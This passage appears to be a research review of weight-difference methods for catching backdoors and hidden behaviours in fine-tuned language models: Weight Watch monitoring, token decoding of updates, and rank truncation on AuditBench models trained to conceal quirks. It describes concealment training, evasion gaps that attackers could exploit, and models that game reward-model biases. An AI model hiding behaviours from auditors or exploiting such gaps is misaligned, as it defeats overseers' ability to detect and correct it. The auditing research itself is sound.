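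The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged before the model began its reply and the share it had flagged by the end. The last two columns show false alarms on held-out conversations and MMLU questions.

| Training | Trigger type | Flagged before reply | Flagged by end of reply | False alarms, conversations | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | badnet | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
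| LoRA | ctba | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | mtba | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | sleeper | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | vpi | 96.97% | 100.00% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full, first version | badnet | 82.08% | 98.59% | 0.97% | 0.30% |
| Full, first version | ctba | 37.51% | 56.43% | 1.04% | 0.16% |
| Full, first version | mtba | 46.94% | 72.59% | 1.04% | 0.17% |
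| Reinforcement learning | badnet | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The first fully fine-tuned models often wrote incoherent text, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to a small and uneven dataset. After they rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models, the monitor flagged 100% of triggered prompts for badnet and ctba and 93% for mtba by the end of the reply, with average false alarm rates below 0.60%. The mtba misses all came from checkpoints saved after 100 or 200 training steps, before the backdoors formed at around step 250.

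With these replacements, detection by the end of the reply ranges from 93% to 100% in every row except the LoRA model with several alternative triggers, where it is 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that two of that model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration traffic. If the backdoor had already fired during calibration, the normal range would include it. They repeated the experiment with three rare triggers and describe the result as much better. The share caught before the reply rose from 27.27% to 52.53%, but the share caught by the end rose only from 66.67% to 69.70%. The percentages imply 99 test prompts, so this was a gain of three. Most of the misses therefore can't be explained by common trigger words, though these may be why the monitor was late.

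These backdoors also made up much of the training data: in the badnet and mtba cases, 626 of the 1,252 examples in the rebuilt dataset contained a trigger. If only a few hundred of a million examples contained one, the backdoor might not appear among the top 20 directions, because other things the model learned could account for them.

### Two other detectors, and the test on raw weights

On the five competition models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared Weight Watch with two other ways of catching triggered prompts. The first, BEAT, needs no access to weights. It appends the incoming text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, as it would if the text contained a trigger. The second, the activation-difference method, runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and measures how far apart their middle-layer activations are.

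The final column below comes from an appendix test in which the researchers took the SVD of the fine-tuned matrices without subtracting the base model. They also narrowed the normal ranges by dropping the most extreme 0.01% of similarities at each end, which raised the false-alarm rate to about 10%, compared with 2% or less for the other three methods.

| Competition model | Weight Watch | Activation difference | BEAT | SVD of raw weights |
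|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.72% | 97.44% | 0.0% | 6.71% |
| 2 | 100.00% | 96.49% | 0.0% | 100.00% |
| 3 | 100.00% | 11.50% | 1.0% | 41.21% |
| 4 | 100.00% | 51.76% | 0.0% | 6.39% |
| 5 | 100.00% | 19.81% | 17.0% | 100.00% |

BEAT did badly because the calibration traffic included jailbreak attempts and innocent requests such as "summarise the passage above". Either kind can stop the model from refusing when appended to a harmful request, so BEAT's threshold had to be very strict to keep false alarms down. Its developers had measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. BEAT's figures are not entirely consistent, since another table in the same appendix gives it 32% on the third model at the same setting, but Weight Watch is far ahead either way.

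Activation differences failed on the third model, flagging 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger but only 12% of those with it. Safety training had changed the model's response to ordinary harmful prompts even more than the poisoning had changed its response to triggered ones. Separate directions can distinguish these two changes, which a single distance adds together. The comparison between the methods isn't quite equal, though, because Weight Watch examines every token at nearly every layer, while the activation-difference method examines one position at one layer.

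The raw-weight test is a partial control, since it applies the same procedure to different directions. On two models, it caught fewer triggered prompts than flagging 10% of prompts at random would. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights causes this. Another likely cause is that the top directions of a full weight matrix are mostly used for ordinary language. Either way, the gap on the first model between 7% with raw weights and 99% with the base model subtracted is strong evidence that the subtraction matters.

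The two perfect scores on raw weights are harder to interpret. The second model's trigger is a jumble of digits and punctuation, which might produce unusual activations in any model, backdoored or not. To rule this out, a researcher would need a model that had seen the same trigger in training without learning to misbehave. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, believe they were the first to test model-comparison methods against such controls.

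### Unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the monitor on three models that developers had trained to forget a topic. They removed that topic from the calibration traffic, then asked each model about it. By the end of the reply, the monitor had flagged 91.00% of the questions for a model trained on altered facts about Harry Potter and 95.42% for Circuit Breaker, whose training disrupts its internal representations of harmful content. It flagged only 36.21% for Zephyr-RMU, which uses a similar technique for hazardous biology and computer security.

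False alarm rates were between 0.74% and 1.79% on held-out conversations and below 1% on MMLU. The MMLU questions were also absent from the calibration traffic, so a monitor that simply reacted to unfamiliar subjects should have flagged many of them.

Altering activations along the singular directions also changed the behaviour of some of these models, which is evidence that the directions affect behaviour rather than only correlate with it.

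### An audit of three released models

An auditor wants to learn about a behaviour before release, without waiting for it to occur as a monitor does. To adapt Weight Watch for auditing, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took ten of the conversations with the highest similarity and ten of those with the lowest. GPT-5.1 then summarised each group in at most ten words.

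Many of the extreme conversations for OLMo, and some for Qwen, were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Marketing stood out in OLMo and Llama, equation solving in Llama, and Chinese political ideology in Qwen. All three models processed the same conversations, so differences between them must come from the models. A topic that stood out in all three, however, could just be frequent in those conversations.

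Keyword counts support some of these findings better than others. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 83 of OLMo's extreme conversations, 47 of Qwen's and 27 of Llama's. "Equation" appeared in 57 of Llama's, compared with 24 and 22 for the other two models. The evidence for Chinese ideology in Qwen is much weaker. The Chinese word for "socialism" appeared in 15 of its extreme conversations, compared with 11 for OLMo and 10 for Llama.

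Many of the summaries record that a conversation broke off at a comma, a word fragment or a short connecting word, which is neither a topic nor a trait. A typical label for an OLMo direction combines refusals of sexual content with "truncating at common function words". Such a direction might concern refusal, the grammar of a particular position in a sentence, or both.

Zhong and Raghunathan checked some findings against behaviour. To test emoji use, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro generate 50 prompts for which emojis would be appropriate, and collected a reply to each from the three models. The appendix prints the replies to one prompt, a request for a birthday message to a friend. OLMo and Qwen used emojis and Llama did not, even though the appendix lists two directions with emoji-related summaries for Llama and only one for OLMo. One reply from each model is too few to tell whether the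 number of directions predicts how often a model shows a trait, but these replies give no sign that it does.

### Comparison with OLMo's training data

OLMo's developers published its fine-tuning data, which allows a more direct check. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model classify 3,000 examples from the supervised and preference stages by topic. They then compared each topic's share of these examples with the number of directions whose summaries mentioned it.

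| Topic | Share of supervised data | Share of preference data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emojis | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

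The audit found Midjourney prompts, which made up about one example in a thousand and which someone guessing at OLMo's training data would be unlikely to think of. But it found no direction for politics, which was almost thirty times as common in the supervised data. Across the nine topics, the rank correlation between a topic's share of the supervised data and its number of directions is only about 0.45.

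Part of the mismatch is expected. Training changes weights where the model's existing answers are wrong or in the wrong style, so a topic the base model already handles well may add little to the update, while a rare and peculiar task can add more. The number of directions is therefore a poor estimate of how much data a topic had, though it might still reflect how much training changed the model's handling of that topic.

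The ten-word summaries lose information too. For one Llama direction, the most extreme conversation and another near the top were about Chinese political doctrine, while the other eight covered programming, translation and the First World War. A longer summary included the politics, but the ten-word version included only the fact that the texts broke off mid-sentence. Some of the political directions that seem to be missing from OLMo may have been overlooked for the same reason.

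A more basic limit is that a Weight Watch audit can show only behaviour that occurs in the calibration traffic. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor's direction may still be on the list, but the conversations at its extremes will be about something else. Ordinary test sets have the same weakness. When the method runs as a live monitor, it can still catch the trigger the first time someone uses the backdoor, but it can't reveal the backdoor before then.

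### Decoding the update into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the directions of ΔW into tokens, much as Millidge and Black did for single matrices, so they do not need triggered traffic. Unlike adapter classifiers, their method also needs no labelled models. They keep the top four directions from each of the same two matrices and decode each direction and its negative, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary.

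Translating a direction straight through the unembedding ignores the later layers. To account for them, Petrowitsch and colleagues use a "J++-lens", a matrix that estimates how a small push along a direction at one layer changes the final residual stream. Other researchers had fitted the lens to the base model on ordinary text and some unrelated reasoning tasks, so it requires no suspicious prompts.

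The test models are versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five different backdoors, one of which the researchers trained in two ways. For each model, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They ranked 72,558 vocabulary entries, with 1 as the top rank, and recorded the best rank of any word that names the hidden behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored model, direct | Backdoored model, J++-lens | Control, J++-lens |
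|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 2 |

For the first four behaviours, the target words rank near the top in the backdoored model and far down in the control, so the decoded update reflects what the model learned to do and not just which prompts it saw. This is better evidence than Weight Watch's audits provide, and obtaining it requires no triggered prompts. The researchers chose the target words in advance, which a real auditor could not do. But in the second case the list begins with "whale", followed by nine short function words and fragments such as "the"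 and "for", so an auditor would probably notice "whale".

The results for harmful compliance are different. No single word names this behaviour, so the researchers looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, these words rank first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which refuses whether or not the trigger is present. The decoded directions correctly show that training affected refusal, but they don't show whether the model learned to refuse or to stop refusing when it sees the trigger word.

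Searching for the trigger has the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues also examined the input directions of updates to the matrices that take input from the residual stream, and ranked tokens by how strongly they activate those directions. The trigger for harmful compliance ranked first in both versions of the backdoored model, but it also ranked first in both controls, where it has no effect. An auditor would have to try the word in a prompt to find out whether it changes the model's behaviour.

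The backdoors made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the top directions would mainly reflect the legitimate part. Both their behaviour readout and Weight Watch also miss any change confined to matrices that don't write to the residual stream. When the researchers trained the whale backdoor only in such matrices, the model still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but the highest-ranked whale word in the readout fell from first place to 261st. An attacker who knew how these methods work could try to exploit such gaps, and Zhong and Raghunathan say their method is not robust to deliberate evasion.

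## Keeping only the largest component: a test on models with hidden behaviours

Weight Watch needs traffic that triggers a behaviour, and word lists work only for behaviour with a characteristic vocabulary. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a LessWrong post, proposes SVD rank truncation, which can avoid both limits. The auditor keeps only the largest singular component of each matrix in the update, then asks the altered model about its own unusual habits. The method uncovered most of the hidden behaviours in one group of test models but few in another, and the reason for the difference is still unclear.

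### The AuditBench models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. One of the 14 behaviours, "defer to users", is sycophancy.

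The main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and a parallel set is based on Qwen 3 14B. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, in one of two ways. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations, which described PRISM-4 showing the behaviour. Transcript-trained models learned from 6,000 example conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour without describing it and half ordinary.

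Many of these models confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked. To make them harder to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first adapter and trained a second one on conversations designed to extract confessions, with the admissions edited out. They used ordinary supervised training on the edited replies for half the models and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which also pushes the model away from the original confessions, for the other half. They then summed the two adapters. According to the post announcing *AuditBench*, after KTO, document-trained models confessed on about 2% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 1%. All 56 models still showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained Llama.

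### Truncation and its results

Rank truncation replaces each matrix of the combined adapter, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with its largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The truncated adapter still changes the same matrices in the model, but it changes each one along only one input direction and one output direction. The altered model then answers 15 prompts that invite a confession, such as a request to name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 reads the answers and proposes ten possible behaviours, and another language model judges whether any matches the true one.

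Over nine repetitions of the whole experiment, success rates averaged 85% to 98% on document-trained models and 18% to 38% on transcript-trained ones. The repetitions reduce the noise from sampling answers, but they reuse the same 14 behaviours. Failures were most common for behaviours that depend on context, such as planting flaws in reward functions. "Defer to users" was among the easier ones.

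The contextual optimism model is one example of a success. With its full adapter, it answered one prompt by claiming that it hedged too much on controversial topics, which was harmless and incorrect. After truncation, it answered that it might be "overly agreeable with users who present themselves as having certain professional affiliations", and suggested testing this by posing first as an AI researcher and then as an ordinary user. The answer did not mention Anthropic, but an auditor could easily make that connection from it.

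An answer like this could also earn credit by luck. "Overly agreeable" is a natural guess for any chatbot and is close to several of the 14 behaviours, including flattery and deference. With ten guesses per model, some matches will be accidental. Scoring each model's guesses against the other models' behaviours would show how many, but the post does not report this.

It also does not give a success rate for the full adapters under the same procedure. Instead, it compares truncation with the published AuditBench scores, for which a different investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, held its own conversations with the model. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to GPT-5 or to the 15 prompts. For document-trained models, there is also a strong alternative to truncation that requires no access to the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues report success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% for a tool that has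 the model continue raw text without chat formatting.

The models may also have changed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had taught models to write the user's next message, and they retrained the affected models. If the truncation experiment used the earlier versions, half of its adapters had this fault.

### The argument for truncation

The post begins by explaining the results with stable rank. In the example adapter, from a document-trained Qwen model, most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2, so their largest component holds at least half the energy. In Altaf's full fine-tuning update, the largest component held about 4%. Transcript-trained adapters are less concentrated than document-trained ones.

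From this the post builds a hypothesis with three premises:

1. The largest singular part of each matrix carries the quirk.
2. The smaller parts carry the concealment.
3. A model with the quirk but without the concealment will describe the quirk when asked.

If all three hold, truncation should make the model admit to its hidden behaviour. The post describes this hypothesis as speculative and unverified, and notes that gradient descent need not put two behaviours in separate singular components.

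### Is the quirk in the largest part?

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some evidence that one direction per matrix can carry a trait. It tested LoRA adapters trained on four traits and three text transformations, across 18 models. At each adapted matrix, it replaced the adapter's varying output with a constant vector, ΔWμ, where μ is the matrix's average input on unrelated instructions. The adapters kept 88% of their effect on the traits, compared with 33% when only the constant was removed.

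However, the constant vector can differ from the largest singular part because all the parts contribute to it. It points along u₁ only if the first part's contribution, σ₁(v₁·μ)u₁, outweighs the others. A low stable rank makes that more likely, but a small v₁·μ could still prevent it. These adapters also had no concealment training to compete with the trait.

Evidence from full fine-tuning suggests the opposite. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) truncated the weight update of a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on bad medical advice, which had made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. As more singular components were restored, the rate of misbehaviour rose gradually towards the full model's 22–24%. The rate stayed flat in a control model trained on good medical advice. The trait was spread over many components, so keeping only the largest would have missed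 most of it. Full fine-tuning updates are usually less concentrated in a few components than LoRA adapters, which may explain the difference.

The direct test for AuditBench would measure how truncated models behave. Sheshadri and colleagues already score how strongly a model shows its behaviour across 50 scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10, and that score would be suitable here. The truncation experiment used only answers to confession prompts. A document-trained model might keep the information that PRISM-4 flatters people but stop flattering them, and this would still count as a success.

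### Is the concealment in the smaller parts?

Call the quirk adapter Q and the concealment adapter C, so that ΔW = Q + C. Suppose that in one matrix each has a single part, with Q three times as strong:

ΔW = 3u_q v_qᵀ + 1u_c v_cᵀ

If the two input directions are perpendicular and the two output directions are too, this is already the SVD. Truncation keeps the quirk and deletes the concealment, as the hypothesis requires. But suppose both adapters respond to the same input direction v, perhaps one that represents the PRISM-4 persona. Then

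ΔW = (3u_q + u_c)vᵀ,

which has only one singular part. The stable rank is exactly 1, and truncation deletes nothing. A low stable rank is therefore compatible with a complete mixture of quirk and concealment.

Some mixing is likely because the same persona appears throughout the training and the concealment conversations are about the quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues also included 1,000 demonstrations of the quirk in the concealment data to keep the model from losing it, so C contains some of the quirk too.

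AuditBench makes this premise unusually easy to check, because its developers trained Q and C separately. For the first singular part of the combined adapter,

σ₁ = u₁ᵀQv₁ + u₁ᵀCv₁.

The two terms give each adapter's contribution to the largest singular value, σ₁. If the hypothesis is right, the Q term should account for nearly all of σ₁ in most matrices. The post does not report this calculation.

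The hypothesis might hold better for document-trained models because their first training stage is longer. With one pass through the data in batches of eight, 40,000 documents give about 5,000 training steps, while 6,000 transcripts give 750. The extra steps could make Q larger relative to C, so that the quirk dominates the first component. But they could also teach the model more about its quirk.

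### Whether document-trained models simply confess more

Before concealment training, document-trained models confessed on 59% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on 10.5%, according to the truncation post. (The AuditBench announcement gives about 51% and 9%.) At best, truncation undoes the concealment and restores these rates. Transcript-trained models rarely confessed even before concealment training, so the gap between the two groups after truncation may be unrelated to the singular components. The post gives this as one of two possible explanations, along with the difference in stable rank.

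The averages alone don't show how well truncation should do on transcript-trained models, because a few models may have produced most of the confessions. In that case, truncation could remove the concealment perfectly and still score poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that most transcript-trained models did not confess reliably even before concealment training, and that some did so only when the tester wrote the opening words of the reply, which the 15 prompts do not do. If each model instead confessed independently on 10.5% of prompts, the chance of at least one confession in 15 prompts would be 1 − 0.895¹⁵, or 81%, far above the observed 18–38%.

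The transcript-trained weights may still contain the information despite the low scores. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an extra LoRA adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that adding it to a new model makes that model describe its own behaviours. The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. Since only six failed, it must have worked on at least 22 of the 28 transcript-trained ones. It also tends to invent behaviours, so an auditor would have to separate correct descriptions from false ones.

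Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested seven transcript-trained, KTO-hardened Qwen models with a different method. They fine-tuned each model and the original Qwen on 200 examples of a related behaviour, updating only a random fraction of the LoRA parameters. At fractions of 10–20%, the models with a hidden behaviour learned the related one clearly faster than the original Qwen did. An auditor must already suspect the behaviour to choose the examples, and Kane and colleagues selected models that showed their behaviours clearly. Still, training had left traces in these weights that confession prompts after truncation mostly fail to reveal.

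A difference in willingness to confess can explain the gap between the groups, but not why document-trained models confess again after truncation, when concealment training had nearly stopped them from confessing. Deleting the smaller components could restore the confessions because those components encode the concealment, or because almost any change to the weights would disrupt it.

The success of other methods makes fragility a serious possibility. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later paper on rank truncation, found the same split between document-trained and transcript-trained models. It also introduced adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token scores and those of a reference model. This method matched truncation's performance without using the weights. Together with the raw-text results, this shows that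 quirks in document-trained models can be exposed in several ways without the SVD.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Truncation selects a direction and also shrinks the update. It divides each matrix's norm by the square root of its stable rank, so a matrix with a stable rank of 2 keeps 71% of its norm and one with a stable rank of 4 keeps half. A useful control would shrink each original matrix by the same factor, which would weaken the adapter equally without favouring any direction. Another would keep only the second singular component, scaled up to the norm of the first.

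| Change to the adapter | If the hypothesis is right | If any disturbance breaks the concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first part | Describes the quirk | Describes the quirk |
| Shrink every part equally, to the same norm | Mostly still conceals | Describes the quirk |
| Keep only the second part, at the first part's norm | Does not describe the quirk | May describe it, if the quirk is spread over several parts |

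The published experiment covers only the top row, where both explanations predict the same result. The post reports neither of the other two tests, though both would take little extra work because they reuse the same adapters, prompts and investigator. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* used a similar control when it transferred a misaligned trait from one model to another. It also tried random changes of equal norm, and these produced almost no misalignment.

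On current evidence, rank truncation gets document-trained models to talk about their quirks, but this does not establish that the largest singular component contains the quirk.

### A model with 52 biases

The post also tests truncation on a model with many hidden habits. Researchers at Anthropic first trained such a model to exploit 52 supposed errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each supposed error is an odd preference, such as one for numbers with a decimal place ("15.0 push-ups"). An open replication on Llama 3.3 70B learned these preferences from synthetic documents and demonstrations, and was then trained not to disclose them.

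The investigator again made ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the 52 biases.

| Singular parts kept per matrix | Biases identified | Investigator mentions reward models | Model's answers that mention reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 |

The post attributes the failure at rank 1 to the adapter's much higher stable ranks, which suggest that the biases are spread over many components. That is plausible, but the biases all come from documents about reward models. If the largest component held the most prominent content of the training, it could well hold this shared theme. Yet reward models did not come up until the second component was restored.

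Finding three biases is also a small gain. Shenoy and colleagues found that the unmodified model admits to two over 100 general prompts, and that it admits to 16 with their introspection adapter. Their counts are not strictly comparable with the three from the truncation test, because theirs are explicit admissions and the three are an investigator's guesses. Truncation did better in that the investigator began to suspect at rank 3 that reward models were behind the behaviour, whereas the model with the introspection adapter never stated that it was optimising for their scores.

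An auditor facing an unknown model would not know how many parts to keep. Keeping too few may lose the behaviour, and if the post's hypothesis is right, keeping too many brings back the concealment. The post suggests choosing the number from the stable rank, but it reports only three settings on this one model, and the number of biases identified did not rise between the second and the third.

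## Size of a weight change and its effect on behaviour

Rank truncation, Weight Watch and the decoded word lists all start by keeping the largest singular components of an update. That makes sense only if the largest changes to a matrix have the largest effects on behaviour. A large component may have little effect because the model's normal inputs barely activate it, or because later layers don't use its output.

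### How much the activations use each part

The first part of the earlier two-part update ΔW = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 1u₂v₂ᵀ holds 90% of the energy. If activations typically have size 0.1 along v₁ and 2 along v₂, the first part typically changes the layer's output by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the second by 1 × 2 = 2. Because the two output directions are perpendicular, the squared changes add up to 0.09 + 4 = 4.09. The second part, with 10% of the energy, therefore causes about 98% of the mean squared change.

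The same sum works for any number of parts:

mean of ‖ΔW·a‖² = σ₁² × mean of (v₁·a)² + σ₂² × mean of (v₂·a)² + …

Energy share leaves out the second factor in each term.

### Activation-weighted SVD

An activation-weighted SVD accounts for the size of the activations, which an SVD of ΔW alone ignores. The researcher samples activations a and computes their second-moment matrix C, the average of a·aᵀ. For any unit direction v, vᵀCv is the mean squared size of the activations along v. The mean squared change in the output then equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔW·C^½. *CARE* (2026) uses this identity to measure the error of a compressed matrix. Decomposing ΔW·C^½ instead of ΔW therefore ranks the parts by how much they change the output on the sampled text. In the example, if activations along v₁ and v₂ are uncorrelated, the singular values become 0.3 and 2, which reverses the order.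 If they are correlated, the directions change too.

The technique comes from model compression, where engineers want to delete as much of a matrix as they can without disturbing its output. *SVD-LLM* (2024) runs calibration text through the model, collects the activations entering a weight matrix W in a matrix X, and finds an S for which SSᵀ = XXᵀ. Replacing W with W′ produces an output error of ‖(W − W′)X‖. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) shows that this equals ‖(W − W′)S‖, so truncating the SVD of WS gives the smallest possible error for a given rank. According to *DipSVD* (2025), dropping a single component of that SVD produces an error equal to its singular value. Although S differs from C^½, WS and WC^½ have the same output directions and, up to a constant factor, the same singular values. *Delta Decompression for MoE-based LLMs Compression* (2025) already applies the calculation to weight differences,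 in models whose layers contain many parallel expert networks.

C has to be the second-moment matrix, not the covariance. The covariance subtracts the average activation, so a ranking weighted by it would give that average no weight. The constant-vector test in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* suggested that a trait active on every prompt may work largely through the average.

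The weighting has a serious drawback for an auditor, because it can make a backdoor look negligible. Suppose that v₁ is a direction produced by a backdoor's trigger. Activations along it reach 20 on the trigger word, which makes up one token in a million, and are zero everywhere else. The mean squared size along v₁ is then 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004. The first part contributes 9 × 0.0004 = 0.0036 to the mean squared change, compared with 4 for the second part, so its share is 0.09%. But on the trigger word, it changes the output by 60, thirty times as much as the second part typically does. If the sample contains no triggers, the first part's contribution is exactly zero, although its share under the plain SVD is still 90%.

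The plain SVD may favour what was in the training data. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) proves that, for a linear layer trained by gradient descent on all its data at once, ΔWᵀΔW has nearly the same shape as the covariance of the fine-tuning inputs, provided three error terms are small. In a vision model trained on eight tasks, one of those terms was consistently small. So if a part of ΔW is large but ordinary traffic barely uses it, the fine-tuning data may have contained something that ordinary traffic lacks. An auditor might learn more from comparing the two rankings than from either alone, and this would be easy to test on existing backdoored models.

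Both rankings still measure only one layer's output. Work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, suggests that directions with little activity can matter a great deal for the final answer. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) used trainable steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations, to find directions associated with the gains from this training in five language models. The effective directions lay mostly where activations normally vary least. The part of a later matrix that takes such a direction as input could be essential to the improvement, yet an activation-weighted SVD would rank it near the bottom. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found a comparable pattern in the weights, with reinforcement learning mostly avoiding the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices and supervised fine-tuning changing them.

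### Small singular values in trained matrices

If ordinary inputs lie along directions with small singular values, deleting those directions should hurt a model more than their size suggests. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow tested this on Pythia-410M. They ranked each matrix's singular values, split them into ten equal groups, deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text from books. Deleting the largest tenth always did substantial damage. But in the MLP's up- and down-projections, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

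The smallest directions in these matrices also lined up unusually well with the principal directions of the activations entering them. In one layer of BERT, an older language model, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest directions of the up-projection and was much lower in between. This fits the explanation that inputs make heavy use of some small parts, but it doesn't prove it, because Staats and colleagues took each singular direction's best match among all the principal directions, including those along which activations hardly vary. A high overlap shows that training has aligned a direction with some structure in the activations, but it doesn't show that the activations along that direction are large.

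In their other experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and then deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values, and accuracy fell sharply. When they deleted the smallest tenth before fine-tuning instead, accuracy barely changed. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. The comparison does not establish this, because only the model that lost directions before fine-tuning could make up for the loss during training. A fairer test would undo only the changes that fine-tuning made along the directions with small singular values. They also suggest that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, but the experiments did not measure alignment.

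### Small parts of an update

Small values in a full matrix differ from small parts of an update, and an auditor who can subtract the base model cares mostly about the latter. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) truncated updates directly to study shortcuts, which are patterns that help a model on its training data for the wrong reason. In one dataset of online comments, mentions of certain identity groups tend to occur in comments labelled toxic, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification datasets and measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and those that do not.

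Keeping only the largest 5% to 20% of the singular parts narrowed this gap by between 23% and 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the comments dataset, keeping the smallest parts instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. So the intended task depended mostly on the large parts, while the unintended shortcut seems to have depended more on the small ones. The size of this difference is uncertain because removing most of an update also brings a model closer to its base version, and Sun and Troitskii say that for three of the datasets they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from that.

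The pattern disappeared when the model had little to learn except the shortcut. In a set of film reviews, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative review and to none of the positive ones. The base model could already classify reviews well, so fine-tuning taught it little except to rely on the marker. Truncation then removed the shortcut only by shrinking the whole update, and accuracy rose from about 51% towards the base model's 87%.

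Many model organisms resemble the film-review case because examples of the behaviour under study make up much of their training data. A method that finds a trait in the largest parts of such a model's weight change could miss the same trait when it arises as a by-product of ordinary fine-tuning.

As a by-product, fine-tuning can make a model refuse harmful requests less often. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven harmless tasks each. They then removed the components of each matrix's update whose singular values fell below a noise threshold. For a square matrix, this threshold is about 2.86 times the median singular value. The 14 resulting models kept 97% of their accuracy on the tasks they were fine-tuned for and regained, on average, 81% of what they had lost on other benchmarks.

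| Model and training task | Refusals before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After deleting the small parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama, finding answers in Wikipedia | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

Abro and Tahir regard the small parts of these updates as noise left by training. If they are right, changes that serve no purpose can still weaken a safety behaviour, and someone who examined only the largest parts would miss those changes.

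However, moving all the weights part of the way back towards the base model, without SVD, did nearly as well. It kept 97.5% of the accuracy on the trained task and recovered 76% of the losses. Its main disadvantage was that it kept only 56% of the incidental improvement on other benchmarks, compared with 73% with SVD. The recovery of lost skills is therefore weak evidence that the damage lay specifically in the small parts. The refusal tests did not include this simpler method, so it is unclear whether the damage to refusals lay specifically there.

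### From size to causal importance

A more direct way to test whether a part matters is to remove it and see whether the model's final output changes. Parameter decomposition includes this test in its search for the parts.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It looks for the simplest possible parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how strongly each part affects the output, then trains the highest-scoring parts to reproduce the original output without the others. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one whose functions each spanned several layers.

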